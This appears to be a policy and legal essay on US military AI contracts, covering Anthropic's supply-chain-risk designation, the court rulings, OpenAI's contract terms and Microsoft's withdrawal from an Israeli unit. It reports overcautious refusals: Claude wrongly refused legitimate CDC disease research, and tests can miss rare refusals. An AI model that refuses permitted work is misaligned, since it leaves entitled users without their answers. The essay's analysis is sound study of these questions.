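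According to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, Google and xAI had already accepted "all lawful use" for GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform, and removed some restrictions from their models. OpenAI accepted the same clause there but supplied the ordinary ChatGPT with its usual guardrails, so ChatGPT could still refuse a user who had a contractual right to an answer.

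Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that a developer shouldn't have this power, because one that controls refusals and updates, and can threaten to leave, influences what an army can do even if officers make every final decision. They propose that the state write and run the filters itself, log every request, and build its systems so it can replace one company's model with another's.

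Their paper proposes a design but doesn't test it. Still, logging and replaceable models seem sensible whoever sets the limits. A complete log would let an inspector reconstruct the colleague's search months later. But a state-run filter would enforce only the state's rules, so a developer that wanted a stricter limit would have only its contract to enforce it, as Anthropic did.

### The refusals at the CDC

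The commercial version of Claude had already refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. The public record doesn't list the refused prompts. Claude probably refused because a disease researcher's questions about a dangerous pathogen can look like those of somebody planning an attack, and a model built for the public can't easily tell the two apart.

The government repeatedly cited the incident in its court papers. But the U.S. District Court found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or even carelessly.

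Anthropic apparently hadn't decided to deny the CDC anything, and it couldn't fix the refusals until it learned of them. But they affected staff much as case-by-case approval would have. A researcher couldn't tell from the usage policy which questions the model would answer, so she had to submit each one to find out. The model wrongly refused within seconds, whereas a human reviewer could have asked who she was and why she needed to know. She could also have appealed to the reviewer's manager, and a careful company would have recorded the decision.

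The Department tests each new Claude Gov model before it goes into service. If the testers include enough realistic requests, they can find many of these refusals and list the kinds of requests the model turns down. The developer could also give customers its own list, so that users could see where the model's behavior differs from a published guideline, such as one against tracking individuals.

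### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon tried to reduce model refusals through its contract with OpenAI. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that The Intercept obtained through a public records lawsuit. The document lists "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables and defines them as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". It doesn't specify which requests they should stop refusing.

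OpenAI denies agreeing to this. Nate Evans, a spokesperson, said that the document appeared to be an early draft from the Pentagon, and that the Pentagon had removed the language after OpenAI rejected it. The Pentagon also denies that the phrase is in any active contract with OpenAI.

There are some reasons for doubt. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A separate paper signed on February 6, 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded contract with the same version number. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The lawyer later said it was not the final version and promised the correct one, but gave no date. The version for classified networks has a section with the same heading, but the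 government blacked out its text.

OpenAI's denial is probably true, since it is specific and releasing the correct document would expose a lie. But the denial also confirms that the Department asked for such a model. Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, thinks "minimal refusal" likely means few or no safeguards. The phrase could also mean that the Department wanted to avoid mistakes like those at the CDC.

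Suppose an agency sends a model 100,000 requests in a month, 100 of which the agency's contract forbids. The model refuses 90 of the forbidden requests and 1,910 harmless ones, a refusal rate of 2%. If OpenAI's engineers eliminated every mistaken refusal, the model would still refuse the 90 forbidden requests, and the rate would be 0.09%. They could lower it further only by letting the model answer requests that the contract forbids.

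A clause that requires a "minimal" rate doesn't specify that engineers should stop at 0.09%. The drafters could avoid this by setting two targets, one for the share of permitted requests that the model refuses (1.9% in the example) and one for the share of forbidden requests that it answers (10%). They would first have to agree on which requests are forbidden, so they would still need written restrictions.

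Lowering a model's refusal rate changes its answers to thousands of future requests, and the change needn't appear in any policy. A developer could keep its published ban on surveillance while supplying a model that helps with surveillance every time, and an outsider who read only the policy wouldn't notice.

### Microsoft's withdrawal from an Israeli unit

Microsoft has withdrawn services from a military customer. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit this. Nine days after the report, the company announced a formal review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to carry it out.

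In an earlier review, Microsoft interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. It announced in May that it had found no evidence that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms (Microsoft, 2025), but acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

Microsoft set a further limit on the second review. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025), Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company doesn't open customers' content in this type of investigation. The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They could see that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of The Guardian's report, but they never listened to a call. Smith thanked the newspaper because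 its sources had information Microsoft could not access.

On September 25, 50 days after the article, Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and the ministry remained a customer for other products.

By then the recordings had apparently gone. The Guardian's sources said up to 8,000 terabytes of intercepted calls had left the Netherlands within days of its report, according to CBS News. Intelligence sources cited in the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* said the unit planned to move them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's decision probably caused the unit some delay and expense but didn't end the surveillance. It did show that a company that runs the service can enforce its terms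 against an army without cutting off the army's other services.

Microsoft's investigation began with a leak, and the company was also under pressure from its employees and investors. A developer whose model runs on a classified American network can expect fewer leaks, because its cleared employees could go to prison for talking to a newspaper. OpenAI's filters might detect a breach without a leak, but only because OpenAI, unlike Microsoft in this investigation, is willing to check what the customer does with the system.

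Microsoft has since tried to catch problems earlier. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* describes an anonymous channel for employees to report concerns and changes to the review the company carries out before signing national security contracts. Microsoft is also reexamining how it manages employees' security clearances outside the United States. It doesn't explain the problem with clearances, but an employee with a foreign clearance may know what a customer is doing and not be allowed to tell the company.

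The same summary mentions a rare example of case-by-case approval for a government at war. In the weeks after the October 7, 2023 attacks, Microsoft gave Israel emergency help to find hostages, beyond its normal commercial terms, approving some requests and refusing others. Microsoft says it exercised significant oversight and considered the privacy of civilians in Gaza. But it hasn't published which requests it refused or what criteria it used, so outsiders can't judge whether its decisions were consistent.

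### Why contract remedies come late

Suppose a whistleblower tells the developer about the colleague's search, and the developer has an ordinary federal contract with their agency. The developer first submits a claim to the contracting officer, the government employee who manages the contract. If the officer rejects the claim, the developer can appeal to a board of contract appeals or sue in the Court of Federal Claims.

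Tillipman expects such a dispute to take months or years, and meanwhile the developer usually has to keep supplying the model. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) explains that the government's standard disputes clause has two versions. The basic version requires a contractor to keep working during disputes "under" the contract, meaning those for which a contract clause provides a remedy. The alternate version also covers disputes merely "related to" the contract. If the contract bans mass surveillance without providing a remedy, the version used could determine whether the developer may suspend service during the dispute.

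A developer that wins a contract claim will usually get money, which is a poor remedy here. The developer lost almost nothing when the colleague ran one more search, and may even have earned a fee for it. The search harmed the people whose phones she tracked, and they aren't parties to the contract.

Many military AI deals aren't ordinary contracts. Anthropic's July 2025 award was an "other transaction" agreement, which Congress created partly to attract companies put off by the usual procurement rules. According to a list by ACC (2025), an association of corporate lawyers, neither the main federal procurement regulation nor the Contract Disputes Act, which governs the claims process, applies to these agreements. The Tucker Act, which allows companies to sue the government for money, still does. According to course material from the Public Contracting Institute, the boards of appeals probably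 can't hear such disputes, though the Court of Federal Claims should be able to, and any other procedure has to be set out in the agreement.

The lack of a standard clause requiring a developer to keep working during a dispute could help one with good negotiators. It could ask for the right to suspend a particular user within a day of finding a breach, or for a neutral expert with a security clearance to rule on the dispute within a week. If it doesn't get such terms, it has little recourse besides a lawsuit.

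Developers can usually end the agreement, and OpenAI says it could do so if the Department broke the terms. But by then the colleague would have her results. A company will also hesitate to end an agreement over one search, because doing so would cut off the thousands of people using the model to summarize supply reports.

The government might not let the company leave, either. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. The Department could keep using the model without Anthropic's help, even after the agreement ended and it lost permission, because Anthropic couldn't shut the model down.

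A developer's position is even weaker when it sells through an integrator. When an analyst uses Claude through Palantir, Anthropic's restrictions are in its agreement with Palantir. If Palantir didn't copy them into its own contract with the Department, the Department could run the year-long search without breaking any promise it had made. Anthropic could then make a claim only against Palantir, which it relies on to reach military customers and which may not have known about the search.

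Anthropic could reduce this problem by requiring Palantir to include the restrictions in every government contract and getting the Department to agree in writing that Anthropic may enforce them directly. But the Department would have to accept a claim from a company it hadn't hired, and Anthropic would still need somebody to tell it about the search.

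## When a supplier refuses the government's terms: exclusion and the courts

A developer has few remedies, all of them slow, when a government customer breaks its contract, while the government can do far more to a developer that refuses its terms. The Department of War had used Claude for about two years under Anthropic's written restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, and both sides knew what those restrictions were. If written restrictions make relations predictable, a disagreement over renewing them should have led to a new contract or an orderly end to the relationship.

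### The ultimatum of February 24

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, during the contract talks. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, attended, and the government did not dispute her account, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He said nothing to suggest that the model was unsafe or open to tampering. But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses.

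If Anthropic refused, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with any government agency or anyone affiliated with the Department. Alternatively, Hegseth might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies put government orders first. He would then declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

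Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, thought these threats contradicted each other because one treated Anthropic as dangerous and the other treated it as indispensable. She was only partly right, because a company can be both. An army has most to fear from an unreliable supplier when it depends on that supplier. It is much harder to believe that Hegseth suspected sabotage, since he would then have been unlikely to threaten to make the company keep supplying software.

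The deadline also came about four months before July 8, the date the January memo had set for the new term, so a supplier that planned around the memo would have expected more time for talks. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Department move to a different supplier if it wanted one. On February 26 he announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the term.

### The orders of February 27

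President Trump posted his order at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. The order required every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies already relying on it, such as the Department, six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during that period.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

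Agencies began to comply that day. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its AI platform for federal employees, and State Department staff received internal messages to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Within a week the Treasury had removed the models and the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended access. The agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

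The formal justification came afterwards. Michael finished his four-page memo on March 2, and Hegseth signed designations under two different laws on March 3. Anthropic received them on March 4, the same day Michael sent his "very close" email. A day or two later, the Department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days and to add the ban to current and future contracts.

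Anthropic had to file two cases because one of the two laws allows challenges only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. It filed both on March 9.

### The California ruling

On March 26, Lin blocked the measures before her. In her final decision on August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and the Fifth Amendment by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that no statute allowed Hegseth to order private companies to stop dealing with Anthropic.

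Much of Lin's evidence on speech came from the government's own documents. Michael's memo described how a "potentially manageable" negotiation with Anthropic had become an unacceptable threat, and one of the steps was the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Department replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin didn't believe this, because the restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Department gave Anthropic a security clearance and a $200 million agreement, and nobody raised a supply chain risk until the disagreement became public.

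She also relied on a concession in a court filing, where the Department said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivery, whatever the contract allowed. If the Department had that fear, Anthropic couldn't have avoided the designation by signing on February 27, and its refusal to sign was not the only reason for the designation. The argument is good, but lawyers wrote the filing months later and may have claimed a broader fear than Hegseth had at the time.

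Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her March order had expressly let it move from Anthropic to other suppliers. A developer that insists on a restriction can therefore still lose the contract, but under her ruling it should not lose anything else.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The appeals court was less sympathetic, and on April 8 it refused to suspend the second designation while the case went on. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

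On September 25 the court upheld that designation by two votes to one, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas that Judge Neomi Rao joined. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) starts from the fact that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. These refusals had stopped government users more than once, and the questions about the Venezuela operation had left the Department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The court found "ample support" for treating this as a national security risk.

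Anthropic's reasons for its restrictions did not affect the court's ruling. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the majority as saying that it had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, but that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The majority also rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim. It agreed that the First Amendment protects the company's advocacy on AI safety and that the exclusion harmed the company, but it found that the advocacy hadn't caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage in which Katsas pointed to the order of events. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Department hired it anyway. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling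 for limits on AI weapons, and the Department kept negotiating. It acted only after he refused the contract term.

The majority decided that any error in failing to give Anthropic advance notice was harmless. The Department sent the company its supporting documents on March 19, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused to change his mind on June 3.

### Why both rulings can stand

The courts reviewed different designations, made under laws that define a supply chain risk differently.

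| | Section 3252 (from 2010) | Section 4713 (from 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies buy, and the data on it |
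| Court that ruled | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The narrower law, passed in 2010, covers an adversary who subverts a system, which means an enemy or at least someone acting like one. Congress passed it because it worried about attacks through a global supply chain, and the Department's 2012 instructions described the danger as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". An American company that openly negotiates its contract doesn't fit that description. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of this law. But the broader law covers "any person", which includes American companies, and a developer that trains a model to refuse some tasks does manipulate its operation in the plain sense of the word.

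The Department may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it, but it can't use the 2010 law to do so, and Hegseth can't forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated business. Lin also found Trump's order to the civilian agencies unlawful.

The two rulings are harder to reconcile on free speech. Both courts considered the same weeks of events and the same social media posts. Lin took Hegseth's complaints about "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling" as evidence that he was punishing speech. Katsas thought such language was a poor guide to whether an action is lawful, and noted that the same post also demanded access for every lawful purpose. The courts can't both be right about why Hegseth acted, but neither ruling cancels the other because each court decided only about the designation before it.

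The refusal of the term is hard to separate from the public criticism, because Amodei refused in public. The refusal seems to have led the Department to drop Anthropic, and the publicity seems to have led it to do so through a presidential post and a ban on all commerce. That would explain why the court reviewing the broadest measures saw a punishment, while the court reviewing a single procurement decision saw a contract dispute.

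### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the 2018 law didn't cover Anthropic either. She had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Henderson interpreted "manipulate" in light of the terms listed before it in the law, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She read it to mean an intentionally subversive and deceptive act, too. If a lease said that tenants may not "smash, burn or otherwise alter" the kitchen, the majority's method would put a tenant who repainted a cupboard in breach, because she had altered the kitchen. Henderson's method would not, because "smash" and "burn" show that the landlord was worried about destruction.

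The text gives the majority some support. Congress wrote "maliciously" before one verb but not before "manipulate", which suggests that a person can manipulate a product without malice. But the majority's reading is broad enough to cover a company that designs its printer to reject other companies' ink, since that company has also manipulated a design to deny a function. An agency head would still have to find that excluding the printer was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Those two conditions are now the main limits on the law, and courts tend to defer to the military on both.

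Henderson concluded that Congress hadn't meant the law to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She added that whoever replaces Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Because she decided that the statute didn't authorize the exclusion, she didn't need to rule on free speech. She concluded that Anthropic didn't meet the law's definition, but the summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says she argued that it did.

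Her distinction between open and hidden restrictions makes sense for supply chain security. A sabotaged chip is dangerous because nobody knows about the sabotage until the chip fails, whereas the Department had Anthropic's two restrictions in writing. Her argument is weaker on the refusals that come from training, which Anthropic discloses in general terms but can't list one by one.

### The Pentagon's case for a clean break

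An army can plan around a restriction it already knows about more easily than around one that might come with the next version of the model.

Anthropic pointed out that it had no "kill switch" for a delivered model. The D.C. Circuit answered that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". An old model soon becomes outdated, and when Anthropic trains its replacement, it gives Claude principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom. Each upgrade would therefore give the company another chance to change what the military's software will do.

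The Department tests each new model, and Lin complained that the record didn't explain why testing wouldn't be enough. One reasonable explanation is that tests can miss rare refusals. Suppose a new version wrongly refuses one in 10,000 requests of a certain kind. If testers try 1,000 such requests, they have about a 90% chance of seeing no refusals. If the Department's staff then send 50,000 a day, they will get an average of five refusals a day, and nobody can predict which requests will be refused. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said at the hearing.

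Dependence on a supplier makes the problem worse. Contractors had built Claude into their own products, so the Department would have had to find out who used it, for what, and whether a refusal there would matter. Hegseth chose, in the majority's words, "a clean break instead of courting the delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every use. Even the clean break allowed 180 days for removal. If Anthropic had refused new terms two years later, with Claude in twice as many systems, removing it would have taken longer, and the country might have been in a worse war.

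Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, wrote the only outside brief that supported the government in the D.C. Circuit. He argues that a company can turn down government business but can't expect to become part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". A supplier of aircraft engines that announces new conditions once the planes are flying puts its customer in a much harder position than a restaurant that chooses its menu.

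The Department wanted to change the terms. Anthropic had announced no new conditions and wanted to keep two existing limits. The worry about future versions also applies to every AI developer. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, and OpenAI's live filters give the company more power to block a task than Anthropic ever had.

Anthropic stood out because it had refused the government's terms. A supplier that refuses once is probably more likely to refuse again, so the Department had a sound reason to stop depending on it. That reason supports letting the agreement lapse and requiring contractors to use another model for military work, but it gives much less support to calling the company a threat. The Department itself kept using Claude during the removal period. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency,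 which is part of the Department, began using Anthropic's newer Mythos model that spring.

### What a supplier risks by stating a restriction

Before February 2026, a developer could assume that the worst outcome of insisting on a restriction was losing the sale, which for Anthropic meant the $200 million agreement. Anthropic told the California court that, by its own estimate, the full set of measures could cost it "multiple billions" in 2026 revenue alone, at least ten times as much. Lin struck down the most damaging measure, the ban on commerce with contractors. But before any judgment, more than 100 customers had contacted Anthropic about the risks of staying, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

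Every challenge to a designation under the 2018 law goes to the D.C. Circuit, so the majority's reading of the law in this case will apply to every future supplier unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), calls the ruling troubling because it widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain where they stand. CCIA had filed a brief on Anthropic's side with three other trade groups, and its members have an obvious interest in limiting the government's power to designate suppliers, but its complaint about uncertainty is correct. The definition now covers any developer that trains refusals into a model, which means nearly all of them, and a supplier can't tell from the statute which of them an agency will designate.

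The ruling also gives developers a perverse incentive to hide their restrictions. A developer that publishes its restrictions gives the agency the evidence for a designation, while one that quietly trains its model to refuse the same tasks meets the definition equally well, but the agency may not find out for years. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* expects contractors to become more careful about publicizing disputes with the Department. This would be bad for the Department too, since it can plan around a restriction only if it knows about it.

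A developer that wants limits still has some choices. It can accept softer wording, as OpenAI and reportedly Google did, and hope the Department honors it. It can sell only to civilian agencies, although their heads can also use the 2018 law. Or it can insist on an exit clause before the first sale. The clause might give both sides a year to end the contract if they can't agree on new terms, and require the developer to support the old model until then. It couldn't prevent a designation, because a contract doesn't override a statute, but it would make it harder for an agency to claim that no less intrusive measure was available.

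### Contractors in the middle

Contractors with little say in the dispute still faced hard questions about their own use of Claude. A shipbuilder, for example, might use Claude for payroll, to help write software for the Navy, and within that software to answer sailors' questions about repairs. Hegseth's February post forbade all three uses. After the two rulings, the shipbuilder can keep using Claude for payroll, which is unrelated to the Navy contract, but must remove the repair assistant.

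The programming is the difficult case. The finished software contains no AI model, and it runs the same whether a person or Claude wrote it. But the 2018 law lets an agency bar subcontracts that use an excluded supplier to perform work for the agency, and a cautious lawyer could say that Claude performed some of this work. In their brief to the California court, trade associations described a "compliance crisis with no clear guidance" over products that Anthropic's model had helped make and the government was already using.

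Many companies will probably choose the simplest option and stop using Anthropic's products. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, Blank Rome lawyers advise contractors to consider whether to stop using them entirely. For a shipbuilder, replacing its payroll software may well cost less than proving to an auditor that the software was never used for Navy work. If enough contractors reason this way, they will create, without anyone ordering it, much of the commercial ban that Lin ruled unlawful.

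Exclusion also hurts the Department. Its contractors lose a tool that it considered excellent, and the next developer with a promising model has to decide whether a military contract is worth the risk to the rest of its business. A developer with few other customers will probably accept, but the developers with the best models tend to have the most other customers.

### Where the appeals stand

On October 13, 2026, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing en banc, in which all the court's active judges can replace the decision of a three-judge panel. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for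 key parts of its reading of the law when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

The court grants few such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably grant this one because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The petition was still pending when his article appeared on November 20, and the designation remains in force in the meantime.

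In California, the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides asked it to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Lin that Hegseth was punishing speech, and the D.C. Circuit maintains its view that he was not, the Supreme Court would have a good reason to take the case.

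## Accountability: who answers for a decision and who can check it

The two courts ruled on whether the government may exclude a supplier that refuses its terms, but neither had to decide who should set limits on military AI. Each arrangement gives that job to different people, who answer to different bosses.

| Arrangement | Who decides | To whom they answer | Who can see the decision | Who can overturn it |
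|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case approval | An executive or review panel at the developer | The company's board and owners | The few people who handled the request | The developer, if it reconsiders |
| Written restrictions | The developer and the government when they agree on the text, then the agency's lawyers when they apply it | The company's board on one side, the secretary and the president on the other | Anyone can read a published restriction, but few people see how the agency applies it | Both sides by changing the contract, or a court, usually too late |
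| Any lawful use | The agency's lawyers and commanders | The secretary, the president and, through elections, the voters | The agency, its inspector general and sometimes congressional committees | The secretary, the president, or a court if someone affected can sue |

Congress could also overturn any of these decisions by passing a law, provided its members know about them.

Suppose one of the 300 Americans on the officer's list went to the consulate to get a visa for a cousin's wedding, and agents now question him at every airport. Under "any lawful use" he could write to an inspector general or his member of Congress, or he could sue, but nobody has told him that the list exists. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who brought it couldn't prove that the government was intercepting their own communications. The traveler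 would have the same trouble proving that he was on the list.

He would be no better off if an executive at the developer had approved the search, since he has no contract with the company and no vote for its board. A published restriction would help him a little, because a reporter could ask the developer whether its ban on mass surveillance covers a search through two million phones. But the reporter would first have to hear about the airport questioning. Who can see a decision matters more than anything else in the table, because bosses, voters and judges can't act on a search they don't know about.

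### Unelected executives and an elected government

Emil Michael called Anthropic's position "undemocratic". According to Lawfare, he said the Department would not let a single supplier impose rules "above and beyond what Congress has passed". Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, said in remarks quoted by TechRadar that the military would obey the Constitution, "not any woke AI company's terms of service".

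Some of the Pentagon's critics share the worry. Heidy Khlaaf, who suspects the Pentagon of wanting models with few or no safeguards, told The Intercept that private corporations shouldn't make decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations". Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, compares an AI developer to Lockheed Martin, maker of the F-35 fighter. Nobody would want the company to sell the jet and then tell the Pentagon which missions it could fly.

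The comparison works well against Anthropic's surveillance restriction, which is about the mission. It works less well against the weapons restriction, which Anthropic defended by arguing that its models weren't reliable enough, much as an aircraft maker tells the air force how fast a jet can fly before the wings are in danger. However, a general who ignores the speed limit in an emergency answers to his own superiors and hasn't broken a contract with Lockheed. If reliability is the only concern, a warning might be enough, without a ban.

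Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, also defends the supplier. He argues that companies in a free economy choose their customers and terms, so Anthropic could keep its restrictions and the Pentagon could buy from someone else. "Neither side gets to conscript the other," he writes. The Pentagon had also used Claude for about two years knowing the restrictions. Officials of an elected government had decided the model was worth having on those terms, and they were free to decide otherwise later.

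Rozenshtein then tests the principle on a case that might appeal to Anthropic's supporters. Suppose a new president takes office in 2029 and xAI refuses to let its models support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. Many people who cheered Anthropic's refusal would want that president to drop xAI, and Rozenshtein thinks the president should be able to. This seems right, and it means that if a supplier can refuse certain uses, the customer can stop buying from it.

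Michael's own standard, "what Congress has passed", is also hard for the Department to meet. Congress never passed a law requiring "any lawful use" terms. Hegseth put them in a memo, and the main American rule on autonomous weapons is a directive that he can rewrite. Voters can judge the secretary for decisions he makes in public, but many of the most important decisions are secret.

More than four months after the February strike on a school in Minab, Iran, neither the US government nor Anthropic had told the public whether a language model played any part. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) noted in July that the Pentagon had still not publicly completed its investigation. According to press reports, commanders had bypassed warnings that their intelligence was out of date, and nobody had publicly attributed the strike to an AI error. Amodei, when asked,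 didn't know whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike. The elected government has the better claim to make these decisions, but that claim is much weaker when voters can't learn what it decided.

### Leaving it to Congress

Rozenshtein and Tillipman want Congress to set the limits, rather than a chief executive or a defense secretary. Tillipman calls the present system "regulation by contract". A contract binds only those who signed it, and nobody designed government purchasing to settle questions about surveillance or killing. Her example is OpenAI's March amendment, which Altman announced in a social media post. No legislature had debated the new wording, and it didn't apply to Google or xAI.

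Rozenshtein also argues on practical grounds that only a law could set limits that outlast a change of supplier. He predicted in February that if Anthropic held firm, the government would get unconstrained AI from another company. Within three months, he was largely right. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) lists eight companies that agreed in May to put their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Some of them negotiated their own limits, but each company's limits apply only to that company.

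Under Rozenshtein's proposal, Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy and on what conditions. It could also tell companies what they must include in or leave out of systems built for the government. Cullen O'Keefe (2026) goes further in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* and proposes requiring congressional approval before the executive branch deploys advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Congress could then examine a system for searching location data before any officer used it. It would not have to approve each search, so the delay would matter much less than the delay from a phone call during an attack. But a Congress led by the president's own party might approve nearly everything.

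Daniel Castro argued for legislation in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026), published the day before Trump's order. He works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a research institute with some corporate funding, so support for legislation extends beyond critics of the technology industry.

Relying on Congress is risky because it has had years to regulate purchased location data and hasn't done so. A law would also need words such as "surveillance" and "human judgment", which government lawyers would interpret in secret, as they do now. A law would settle what the government may do, but a supplier could find a legal use wrong and would still have reason to set its own terms. If Congress authorized mass surveillance, for example, Anthropic would presumably still not want to sell a model for it. Until Congress acts, developers and the Department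 have to agree on contract terms without such a law.

Americans probably favor limits. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) reported "overwhelming concerns" in a 2026 national poll about government surveillance with AI and about autonomous weapons without human oversight. ARI campaigns for such limits, so its polling should be treated with some caution. Legislators also can't infer from concern about a use who should restrict it, since a worried voter might trust Congress, the Pentagon's lawyers or the supplier. It would be more useful for pollsters to ask a random sample of adults to choose among the three. They could remind half the sample that a ban on autonomous weapons may cover a laser that protects sleeping soldiers from drones. If the two halves gave very different answers, politicians shouldn't give much weight to either.

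### What publication can and can't reach

A published restriction lets employees, reporters and members of Congress compare a company's conduct with its promises, if the restriction is specific enough for them to tell when the company has broken it. But the terms for a military customer may be unpublished, and a developer's best-known public document may not apply to that customer.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a "constitution" setting out the values it wants Claude to have. It tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. But Anthropic wrote the document for its general-access models, and the text mentions models for specialized uses that "don't fully fit" it. Gilad Abiri (2026) points out in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that the company told TIME that models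 for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution".

Abiri, a law professor, concludes that the constitution doesn't govern the military models and that perhaps no published rules do. Anthropic's wording is a little looser, since a model that doesn't "fully fit" the constitution might still follow most of it. But outsiders can't tell which parts it follows, so nobody can hold Anthropic to the passage about the soldier in military use, where real soldiers are involved.

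Abiri also argues that publishing a document doesn't make its writers accountable to the people it affects. Anthropic wrote the constitution and put its own instructions above those of customers and users. In 2023 the company tried a more democratic approach with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. They asked about 1,000 Americans, chosen to be representative, to contribute principles for a model. Roughly half of these principles overlapped with Anthropic's. A model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's and performed as well on language and reasoning. Abiri faults the company for leaving the lessons of that experiment out of the 2026 constitution.

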